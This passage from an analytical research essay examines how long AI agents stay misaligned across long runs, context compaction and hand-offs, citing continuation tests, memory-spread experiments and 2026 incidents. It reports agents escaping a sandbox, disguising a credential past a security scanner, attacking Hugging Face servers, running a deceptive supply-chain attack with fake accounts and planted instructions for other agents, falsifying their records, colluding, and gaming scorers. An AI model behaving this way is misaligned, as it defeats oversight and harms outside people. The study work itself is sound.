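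The tests covered science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, and used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard problems take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same problem. On the software repairs, error-incoherence was higher in runs with more actions than the median than in shorter runs, even though both were about as successful.

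Greater capability didn't reliably make models more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second result was less clear. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it.

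This is good evidence that long tasks produce inconsistent results, but error-incoherence compares separate runs, so it doesn't show whether the agent behaved consistently within any one of them. Suppose an agent sabotages its task from start to finish in 1% of runs and does the job properly in the other 99%. If success scores 1 and sabotage scores 0, the average squared error is 0.01, of which 0.0001 is squared bias and 0.0099 is variance. Error-incoherence is therefore 99%. For any failure rate q, it is 1 − q.

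Rare triggers would produce this pattern. Because most runs never encounter a trigger, misbehavior in the few that do adds almost entirely to the variance, however determined the agent is once it has gone wrong. A high score is therefore evidence against persistent misalignment, in which every copy shares a bad goal, but not against a rare misaligned state that lasts for days.

The link between length and incoherence is also hard to interpret. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Claude Sonnet 4. Runs that become long on their own may do so because something has already gone wrong, in which case leaving an agent running for longer would not in itself make it less coherent.

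Hägele and colleagues also qualify their conclusion because they measured tasks with definite right answers, on which they believe the models' training matched what people wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to make up most of the error as models improve. An agent that has learned to value passing tests over writing working code could then pursue the wrong goal consistently and competently.

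### Long plans and single acts

Suppose they are right, and agents that go wrong also wander from one aim to another. This would give more protection against long plans than short ones. If an agent has a 5% chance at each step of dropping its current aim, it completes a one-step act 95% of the time, assuming it has the necessary skill and access. It sticks with a ten-step plan to the end about 60% of the time, and with a 100-step plan about 0.6% of the time.

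Incoherence would make long plans much less likely, and an agent like this would almost never gain covert control of a company's servers. It could still do many kinds of short-term damage, such as deleting a backup or publishing a password. Over 1,000 steps it would take up about 50 different aims, and any of them might include a destructive act.

The drop from 95% to 0.6% depends on the agent forgetting or abandoning its aim completely. If the agent stops pursuing the plan but later returns to it, for example because it left itself a list of next steps, the drop is smaller.

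An agent can also drop one harmful plan and remain misaligned. For example, it might give up on disabling the monitor and start deleting old test results. A study that recorded only whether the original plan continued would count this as a recovery and overestimate r.

Repetition can reduce incoherence in some settings. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

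### Estimating the recovery rate

None of these studies directly measures the recovery rate of misaligned agents. To do so, researchers would have to put many agents into a misaligned state, leave them running without help, and record how many steps and hours each one took to recover. If an agent was still misaligned at the end, they would record the duration of its misalignment as unknown.

Menon and colleagues come closest to measuring how long a misaligned state lasts, because their agents start from a bad record and receive a score at every step. They report average scores and which models consistently recovered, but not how many steps each run took to recover. We can still use their usual design of ten runs with ten steps each to estimate how much a test of recovery time could reveal, if we assume that the recovery rate is constant and that a run counts as recovered once its drift score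 reaches zero.

If all ten runs of a model recovered, its recovery rate would probably be at least 0.13 per step, so the misaligned state would last about seven steps or less on average. If none recovered, the rate would probably be below 0.03 per step, and the state would last at least 33 steps on average. (Both limits use the usual 95% standard.) The second result would not distinguish a state that lasts 34 steps from one that never ends.

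Researchers could study longer runs by measuring every runaway spell in the 100-step logs from *BioBlue*, including spells that stop and start again. This would give a recovery rate, but only for two models from 2024 and for a failure loosely related to misalignment. Repeating the insider-trading example from *The Assistant Axis* many times, with the same change of subject each time, could give another recovery rate, measured in turns of conversation.

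The differences between models suggest that a single value of r for all models would be misleading. GPT-5.1 returned within ten steps in every version of the trading test, while Qwen3-235B took over the same records and did not. An operator who used GPT-5.1's result to estimate the risk from Qwen3-235B would greatly underestimate it.

Tests this short can't measure slow recovery, which matters most for long episodes. If a step takes one minute, the earlier example of r = 0.5 per hour, in which the average state lasts two hours, is a rate of about 0.008 per step. Ten runs of ten steps would show no recoveries 43% of the time, even though the agents would recover without intervention if the runs lasted an afternoon. Eight-hour runs could distinguish that rate from one ten times slower.

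## Experiments on whether misalignment survives summaries and hand-offs

The agents in the trading tests kept their full record from one step to the next, which an agent on a long job can't do. In the three-day migration, each of about 35 compactions could drop the false claim about the monitor or carry it forward. Researchers have tested parts of this process, including what a model does when it can still see the whole bad record.

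### Continuing a record of misconduct

A continuation test gives a model a partly completed record of misconduct, presented as its own past, and checks what the model does next. Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generally continued an attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control once it believed it had begun one. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to the user, in this case an earlier instance of the model.

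Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a test in which a model adds one response to a record of an agent's misconduct. Wang and colleagues, who include Taylor, describe the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes records of agents stealing model weights, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission, including realistic tool errors. Claude Sonnet 4 checks whether each record looks real, and the record is redrafted until it passes. The test then picks one of the later messages that show misconduct and cuts the record just before it. The tested model receives the shortened record and the same tools, then writes its response. Claude Sonnet 4 grades only that response, checking whether it continues the misconduct and whether it openly acknowledges that the earlier actions were wrong.

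Across 500 records, GPT-5.2 continued the misconduct about 6% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is larger than Haiku 4.5 but slightly older, continued about 24% of the time, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 42%. A model's release date predicted its result better than its size did.

Models stopped misbehaving far more often than they acknowledged the earlier misconduct. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged it in about 48% of cases, Haiku 4.5 in 38% and Sonnet 4.5 in 17%, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. On a long job, this could matter at the next compaction. The summary can include an objection to the bypass if the agent has raised one, but otherwise the record still shows the bypass as finished work.

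A single response also can't establish that a model has recovered, because the model passes if its next action happens to be ordinary work. A 6% rate could mean different things for a longer run. If GPT-5.2 had an independent 6% chance of resuming the misconduct at each step, it would almost certainly do so within 100 steps. But if it always continued the misconduct in the same 6% of records and never in the others, the rate would stay at 6% however many steps it ran.

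UK AISI has since built a more detailed test, in which the model works as a research agent inside an AI company. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) describes the method. Another model first generates a realistic history in which both the reasoning and the actions show an intent to sabotage safety research. AISI then cuts this history off at various points and checks whether the tested model discloses and corrects the sabotage or actively continues it.

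When started with a history of research sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time and Opus 4.6 3%. Opus 4.7 never did. None of the four sabotaged research without such a history, so tests that only use a clean start would have missed the behaviour in three of them. AISI doesn't know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

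Mythos Preview also often reasoned about sabotage privately while presenting its work as harmless. When the planted history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, its private reasoning and visible output disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI can't explain the difference. If this happened on a long job, a summary based on the visible output would describe the sabotage as ordinary progress.

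Both tests hand over the whole record, so neither involves a compaction. In September 2026, a researcher working with AISI staff announced a wider test that would also check whether misalignment carries over through compaction summaries, memory files, shared code and messages between agents. The researcher promised a release within weeks and said that models sometimes continued misaligned actions in preliminary runs, but gave no rates. The full results don't appear to be public yet.

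### Whether models notice that the record is planted

A model that recognises a planted history may refuse to continue it for reasons that wouldn't apply to its own misconduct. After Taylor's test, Wang and colleagues asked each model whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said no in 88% of cases.

That figure probably overstates how well the model recognises planted text. The question mentioned a possible "prefill attack", in which someone inserts text into a model's side of a conversation. The test also didn't compare planted misconduct with misconduct the model had committed, because researchers find it hard to get a current model to commit any. In a separate test on software repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. A model that denies nearly everything would score very well on planted records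 even if it couldn't recognise them.

Wang and colleagues could run proper comparisons on harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They planted an answer that went against the model's usual preference, then asked the model whether it had written the text. Opus 4.5 caught between 9% and 35% of the planted answers, depending on where in the conversation they were, and never disowned its own. With the strongest prompting, it caught 95% of one type of planted answer. But when the researchers simply asked models to continue altered conversations, almost none mentioned the alteration.

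Models can also reject planted text without recognising it as planted. Opus 4.5 moved away from planted reasoning 87% of the time when the questions concerned ethics or power-seeking, compared with 49% on harmless questions, but its ability to identify the text as planted fell almost to chance. It usually treated the text as its own mistake, in one case writing that its first answer had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". This is some evidence that refusals in the continuation tests partly reflect a real tendency to correct course. However, it comes from short answers to questions, and an agent with hours of apparent work behind it might be less likely to reverse itself.

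Some clues that a record was planted can be avoided. In one set of records, the testing software had inserted hidden tags into the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed the results. Disguising the whole situation is harder, and AISI found that all four models it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the measured continuation rates are too low.

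Other features of the tests could make the rates too high. A model may continue a record because it treats the record as a story and plays the part. The records also show flagrant misconduct already well under way, and a model that would continue it might never have reached that point on its own. Whether the model is role-playing makes little difference to the damage, since a deleted backup is gone either way. It matters more for predicting how often agents will misbehave in real use, because the log files and error messages of a codebase migration don't read much like a story about a rogue AI, so they may be less likely to prompt role-play.

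Planted records are more realistic as a test of hand-offs because, as AISI points out, a model that takes over another's work really does receive a history it didn't produce. Compaction in Codex is somewhat similar, since it introduces the summary as the work of another language model. An agent that treats its history as another model's work in a test might also do so after a real compaction. It is unclear whether this would make the agent more critical of the summary or more likely to defer to it.

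### How a summary turns a guess into a fact

There is better evidence that summaries pass on false claims, though it concerns ordinary errors rather than misalignment. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) argues that after compaction an agent can't distinguish what the original record established from what the summarising model inferred, and treats both as fact. The paper traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent took that action to carry out a specific entry in the summary. Two independent rounds of checking agreed on every run.

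The analysis started with failed runs, so it doesn't show how often summaries cause failures. Agents presumably follow summary entries in successful runs too. But the analysis does support one step in the migration example, where the agent acts on a claim about the monitor that it can no longer trace to its source.

The paper's remedy is to check each entry against the original history before the agent sees the summary, and to delete entries that the history doesn't support. That should remove claims the summarising model made up. It might not remove the claim that the monitor corrupts builds, because that claim appears in a log in the history. The check would also have to cover whether the log was a trustworthy source for that claim.

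Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, uses a simpler precaution, which is to put a notice above every summary with an instruction to treat the summary "as background reference, NOT as active instructions". This might help if the summary contains an order to avoid the monitor. It seems less useful against a false description of the monitor, which an agent can accept as background and still act on.

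### Misaligned aims in memory and files

Das and colleagues tested a hand-off from start to finish in their experiments with inherited notes. In one of their 20 scenarios, the first agent's instructions lead it to regard a folder of documentation as a security risk that someone should delete. It has no delete tool, so it leaves a note in its memory. The second agent, asked only to save some code changes, reads the note, finds the folder and deletes the team's only copy of its operating procedures.

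Across 11 models, the second agent carried out the first agent's goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal outright. Some of those instructions also told the first agent to record the goal for later sessions, so part of this result is obedience. The rate was 18% when the instructions described only what the first agent cared about, without stating a harmful goal or mentioning passing one on. The 18% figure is more informative, although Das and colleagues still wrote those instructions to produce misalignment. When they removed the misaligned goal from the first agent's prompt, no misalignment spread to the second agent.

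Restricting the memory tool made the goal spread less often but didn't stop it. In a comparison of 156 combinations of scenario and model, the goal spread in 71% of runs without any defence and in 34% when another model checked each memory. Removing the memory tool cut the rate to 11%. Agents without the tool wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, but the second agent acted on it much less often.

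These rates don't transfer directly to compaction. Das and colleagues' second agent has an unrelated task and meets the goal as one note among its materials. After a compaction, the agent resumes the same task and the summary is its main guide to what it was doing, which could make an inherited aim more influential. On the other hand, the first agent had a particular reason to leave a note, since it couldn't act itself. (Mallen's argument for Redwood Research that long-term goals are "sticky" would predict such notes, but here the researchers supplied the goals.)

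Some agents can also carry information past a compaction without relying on the summary. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Shortly before each compaction, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to its memory files. The agent can edit those files and the operating instructions that the framework loads on every turn. An agent that is misaligned just before a compaction could therefore write its aim into its own instructions, which later compactions would not change.

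### When compaction loses a safety instruction

Compaction can also cause harm by dropping a rule the agent had been following, even if nothing has gone wrong beforehand. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with nine rules and seven models. In one task, the agent learns early on that it must never send email outside the company. It then does a long stretch of unrelated work that triggers a compaction, after which it receives a request to email an outsider. A program checks the recipient's address in the agent's next tool call, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

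No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of runs. The email task had one of the largest increases, at 62 percentage points. Rates varied widely between models, from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5.

The missing rule almost certainly caused the violations. Agents never broke the rule when a judge model found that it had survived in the summary. They broke it 38% of the time when it had dropped out, compared with 47% when nobody had stated a rule. Chen also edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. Deleting the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and restoring it brought the rate to zero. A longer context that still contained the rule led to no violations, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

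Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs for each pairing. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen attributes the failure to the summarising model alone. That model does seem to be a cause, since GLM's summaries were much safer whichever model used them. But the choice of agent also matters, because Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. A safety test in which the agent can see its rules would not reveal the problem.

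Violations rose most, by 50 points, for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email. They rose by 6 points for things the models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. The instruction to leave the company's monitor alone could fall into either group. Chen's models never disabled audit logging, even after compaction, but rerouting the output of one test script is a much less obvious offence.

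Thirty per cent is probably too high for a carefully designed agent, because Chen deliberately used very short summaries. When he limited summaries to 300 words, they kept the rule 88% of the time and agents broke it in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, summaries kept the rule 23% of the time and agents broke it in 28% of runs. Codex also specifically instructs the model to include constraints and user preferences in its summaries. Rules in the system prompt, which the harness kept through compaction, remained as effective as before, while rules from a user message lost the most effectiveness.

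This suggests copying the rule back into the context after every compaction. In Chen's main tests, this reduced violations to zero and used about 47 tokens, though he reports that it still fails in some harder cases. Without this copy, an attacker can make the loss more likely by planting instructions for the summarising model to omit the rule. Chen's most refined version of this attack worked against every model and raised one model's violation rate from zero to 65%.

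An agent that has lost a rule may be doing what someone asked, with no information that anyone objects, so it isn't necessarily misaligned. But it is less able to recover than the trading agents were. They could refer back to a system prompt that still contained the right goal, whereas this agent has no copy of the rule until a person repeats it.

Common benchmarks are unlikely to reveal that summaries have dropped constraints. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 depended little on when compaction occurred, because the objective was fixed and the agents could re-read their work from disk. Summaries still dropped some of the constraints. The paper hypothesizes that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that the lost constraints can include bans on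 certain tools and requirements to verify something before acting.

If that hypothesis is right, compaction might preserve the migration agent's misaligned aim and discard the rule against it, because "Test runs bypass the monitor because it corrupts builds" looks necessary for continuing the job, while "don't interfere with company monitoring" looks like background. An aim unrelated to the job, such as copying the model's weights, would be less likely to appear in the summary and might disappear sooner. No published experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of aim.

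### How many compactions an aim survives

Nobody appears to have measured how many compactions a misaligned goal survives, and the September announcement lists this among the experiments still to do. The nearest result is from Das and colleagues, who found that goals in memory can last through 100 sessions of unrelated work. But compaction rewrites the agent's history each time, while a memory note can stay word for word the same until an agent edits it, so a goal that lasts 100 sessions in memory might not survive five compactions.

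Small differences in the survival rate would have large effects over a long job. If each compaction independently has a 90% chance of preserving the aim, the aim has a 2.5% chance of lasting through all 35 of the migration's compactions. At a 98% survival rate, that chance is 49%. With a compaction every two hours and nothing else ending the state, a 90% survival rate is equivalent to a recovery rate of about 0.05 per hour in the two-state model. This is the slow recovery rate at which the capable agent had a 47% chance of completing its eight-hour sabotage.

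The compactions are unlikely to be independent. The first is probably the most important, because it determines whether a planted line becomes an entry in the summary. Later summaries may then keep the entry or drop it to make room for other material. A test of ten successive compactions would be informative, since 35% of aims would survive at the lower rate and 82% at the higher one. For now, the main evidence from an actual run is AISI's July 2026 incident, in which an agent's unsanctioned aim survived several compactions, but a rate can't be estimated from one case.

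## Incidents in which agents pursued unsanctioned ends for hours or days

In most of the experiments so far, researchers either put the bad behaviour into an agent's context or pushed the agent towards it. Nobody did that in three incidents that came to light in July and August 2026. In each, agents working on a test of their abilities met an obstacle, then spent between an hour and several days getting round limits their operators wanted them to respect. The incidents show what agents can do when they go wrong and have a long time to run. They are weaker evidence about transient misalignment, because the agents might have behaved this way on any difficult task.

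### An hour on a blocked upload

The first case involves the internal OpenAI model mentioned earlier, which the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a training method that significantly improved the result. Its instructions were to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results to a public project on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

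The model was in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to block access to outside sites. It took an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its result on GitHub. Earlier models didn't find one and gave up on this part of the task. An hour is longer than nearly all of the Claude Code turns that Anthropic timed.

Following the wrong instructions could have been an honest mistake. The contest's instructions worked like an accidental prompt injection, and the model may have forgotten the instruction about Slack. OpenAI's models tended to forget instructions on long runs, though OpenAI doesn't say that this happened here. Getting round the sandbox is harder to excuse, because the block was a sign that the model wasn't supposed to reach GitHub.

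The misaligned state apparently ended because the agent succeeded. Once the result was online, getting round the sandbox served no further purpose. In the two-state model, by contrast, recovery doesn't depend on what the agent has achieved.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus 4.7 used the submission's method. This shows that other agents can reuse what one agent leaves in public, even after the first agent's owner has withdrawn it. Nothing was wrong with the method, so this wasn't a case of misalignment spreading.

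On another problem, the same model saw that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised a credential to get past the scanner. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that this was its purpose, so a user who read the comments could have intervened. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

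### Four days on a shared message board

A much larger incident began on 7 July, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes it in detail. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

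Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that any other route would count as a failure. However, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which makes those tasks impossible.

Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they all installed software from the same internal server, where they could see traces of one another's activity. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the server to post a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the server.

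Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would apparently have earned them full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of their misconduct over the following days was therefore an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't have, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

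This false belief was part of a hand-off. About ten hours after the board started, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had set it up, and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, along with a warning that the scorer was strict. The new agent accepted some of this without checking, reasoning that its predecessor had already inspected the relevant code. (It could also have picked up the belief about the scorer from the paper.)

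The new agent inherited a single agent's attempt to cheat and turned it into a project involving hundreds of agents. It became one of the board's main organisers and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

The agents then turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for records that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others switched to helping with the attack. By that afternoon, agents were running their own code on those servers.

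About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning but decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it".

A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but it asked the board first and dropped the idea when another agent objected that the email would manipulate a real person. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

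At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. The attack's 11 most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. The cause is unknown, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut the agents down, because the agents had not discussed a shared deadline. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the agents that remained. At least one of them mistook the lockout for maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait for access to return, so it still had its aim even though the lockout had stopped its attack.

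The messages and files remained after the agents stopped. A later group of agents found the board and started signing their messages to prove who had sent them, a practice the first group had introduced only on 13 July. Some agents had also left small programs running that were meant to send information about the scorer to the board after the agents had finished.

The board could also preserve information that an agent had lost from its context. System resets sometimes wiped an agent's recent history, and one agent found messages on the board that it didn't remember writing. Clearing the context had helped in the trading experiments, but here an agent could read about the same projects again on the board after a reset.

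The investigation has several weaknesses. Because there was too much material for people to read, GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. It made errors, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

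The agents had also tampered with the evidence, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had successfully falsified part of its own record. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people. More skilful tampering could have escaped notice. The investigators did not cover the period after 13 July, when OpenAI says agents broke into more of its systems.

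### A day and a half on the wrong project

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with its own hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and most of the activity was part of one sustained effort by a single agent. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

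In the most serious case, the agent mistakenly thought a public software project on GitHub was connected to its challenge. It proposed a change containing malicious code and tried to get the project's maintainers, who approve changes, to accept it. It created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, emailed the maintainers under false names, and planted instructions intended for other AI coding agents.

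According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which cites Reuters, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent publicly denied this, used its second account to support the denial and considered adopting a new identity. A maintainer refused the change. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report whose timeline of the case covers 34.5 hours.

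The student's warning helped stop the attack from succeeding, but the agent kept running until AISI stopped it on the morning of 28 July, after AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. Some of the earlier actions had gone unnoticed for up to three days because AISI's monitoring wasn't designed to watch the tests as they ran.

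By then, one agent had posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material. Later agents had already found and used these. Willison reports that in the main case the agent also left a fake message telling the next AI agent that the malicious change had been approved and was waiting to be added. An agent that trusted the message would have taken on the attack as ordinary unfinished work, as it might after reading a bad compaction summary. AISI and GitHub later removed the material.

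AISI thinks the agents acted this way to complete a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the permitted scope. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, since in other runs agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its evidence on this is mixed. An agent that thought the maintainers were part of a simulation wouldn't have knowingly deceived a real person, but the maintainers would have faced the same risk.

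| | OpenAI's long-running model | Hugging Face attack | AISI's cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set it off | Conflicting instructions, then a blocked upload | Usually an impossible task, followed by contact with the message board | A hard task, which in some runs seemed impossible because of a faulty prompt |
| How long it lasted | About an hour | More than four days on the board, including about two days of attack | 34.5 hours in the main case |
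| What ended it | The agent succeeded | Many agents stopped at once for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest | AISI shut down every run |
| What outlasted the agent | A sound training method, which others reused | Messages, files and working practices, some of which later agents adopted | Accounts and messages, which later agents used |

### Did the agents recover?

None of the three incidents ended with agents clearly recovering. One agent achieved its goal, and the two longer incidents ended mainly because something external stopped the agents. We therefore know only the minimum time that many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were misaligned.

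Even so, the attack is hard to reconcile with the faster recovery rate used earlier. The number of agents joining peaked between eight and nine in the morning on 11 July. If each agent had independently recovered at a rate of r = 0.5 per hour, only about 2% of those that joined at half past eight would still have been taking part at four in the afternoon. But the vast majority of agents using the board that afternoon were participating. Some of them had joined later, and agents kept seeing new reasons on the board to continue, so any that lost interest could soon have rejoined. The calculation suggests that recovery is slow when the trigger is constantly present, but it doesn't give a recovery rate for an agent working alone.

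Some agents abandoned a harmful plan but kept the aim behind it, so they had not recovered. The organiser with the large budget seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the agents it had assigned found no connection to the programs in their tasks. Another agent planted a program to interfere with scoring, then deleted it minutes before finishing because it had decided the program was more likely to ruin its own score than to improve it.

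The right instruction in the context had helped some of the trading agents recover, but it didn't help the ExploitGym agents much. They had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw and discussed this rule extensively, yet put enormous effort into getting round it. They still knew what their operator wanted, but treated it as an obstacle to passing the test.

### Temporary states or a general readiness to cheat

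One could object that the misalignment in these incidents is persistent rather than transient. Training may have made the models willing to finish a task by any means. If so, the same behaviour would appear in any episode, and ending an episode would offer little protection.

Events at OpenAI before the attack support this view. In late June, agents used the company's software server as a message board. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased their messages. Little more than a day after the tests restarted, new agents had created two more boards. The agent that set up the main one didn't know about the other. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Erasing the messages did not remove the tendency to communicate in this way.

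Differences between models support the same conclusion. Earlier OpenAI models gave up when blocked by the sandbox that the long-running model got around. In AISI's tests, unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%), and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The models faced the same two sets of challenges, so much of the difference probably comes from what each had learned in training.

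But the tendency didn't appear in every episode. In 34 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action that AISI found. At OpenAI, the share of agents on the board taking part in the Hugging Face attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours of one agent's discovery. The agents' weights and tasks stayed the same, and the main change was the information on the board. However, most of these agents were already trying to fool the scorer, and the board gave them a more harmful way to do it.

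The share of agents that joined the board is harder to interpret. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and 30% of them had impossible tasks, the 1,200 agents on the board would include at most 20% of those 6,000. The rest of the 6,000 may have behaved well, run out of budget early or cheated in some other way. The server also held about 18.8 million other entries, and a sample suggested that over 90% were related to cheating on hacking tasks. The investigators selected most of their transcripts because the agents had used the board, so the transcripts can't show how common cheating was elsewhere.

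The phrase "by any means" also overstates what happened. The agent that planned to email a dataset owner dropped the idea, though it might have worked, and another agent left Hugging Face's machines running. Both agents were otherwise breaking the rules, so their restraint was inconsistent, but it suggests that the models kept some constraints even while misaligned.

I think the evidence best fits a mixture of the two explanations, in which the models have a lasting tendency to break rules when stuck and something in the episode triggers it.

 

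That makes each misaligned state transient, though the model remains susceptible to it. The same was true of the planted line in the migration example, but here the trigger is much more common. Agents on long jobs often get stuck, and this has many more chances to happen in a three-day job than in a ten-minute chat. The rate used earlier, one trigger per thousand hours, could be far too low for a model that reacts this way to ordinary obstacles.

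Compaction is also less likely to help when the trigger is the task itself, because the harness has to preserve the task, whereas a planted line in a log may drop out of the summary. This may be why the unsanctioned aim in AISI's incident survived several compactions. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so those agents probably also kept trying to cheat across many context windows, each of which would have contained the same impossible task.

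Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting an agent start cheating on an impossible task, then telling it that the task was faulty and giving it one it could solve. If the agent went back to honest work, its misalignment depended on being stuck. If it kept cheating, being stuck would explain only how the behaviour began. Correcting the ExploitGym agents' false belief about the scorer would have been a weaker test, because they could then have submitted the flags they had worked out.

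In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI gave eight recent models hacking challenges in 100 varied scenarios and measured whether they would attack software belonging to people with no connection to the challenge. A simulator produced the results of the models' actions, so nothing reached the real internet. These tests can show how readily different models start such an attack, which a single incident can't. They don't directly measure whether a model would stop once the obstacle was gone.

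The conditions also limit what we can learn from the incidents about ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and had deliberately given the agents internet access. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary. OpenAI had switched off the same kind of filter for GPT-5.6 Sol. In both tests, the agents' task was to break into systems, so attacking the wrong target was closer to the assigned work than it would be for an agent updating a software library.

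The incident with the blocked upload is less open to that objection, because training a small language model has nothing to do with hacking. Something similar happened when OpenAI replayed some of the long-running model's earlier sessions with new safeguards. After finding that a resource it had been using was missing, the model explored other machines and tried unsuccessfully, for no good reason, to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI judged this to be of low severity, but an ordinary obstacle still led the agent beyond its permitted limits.

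### What the extra time made possible

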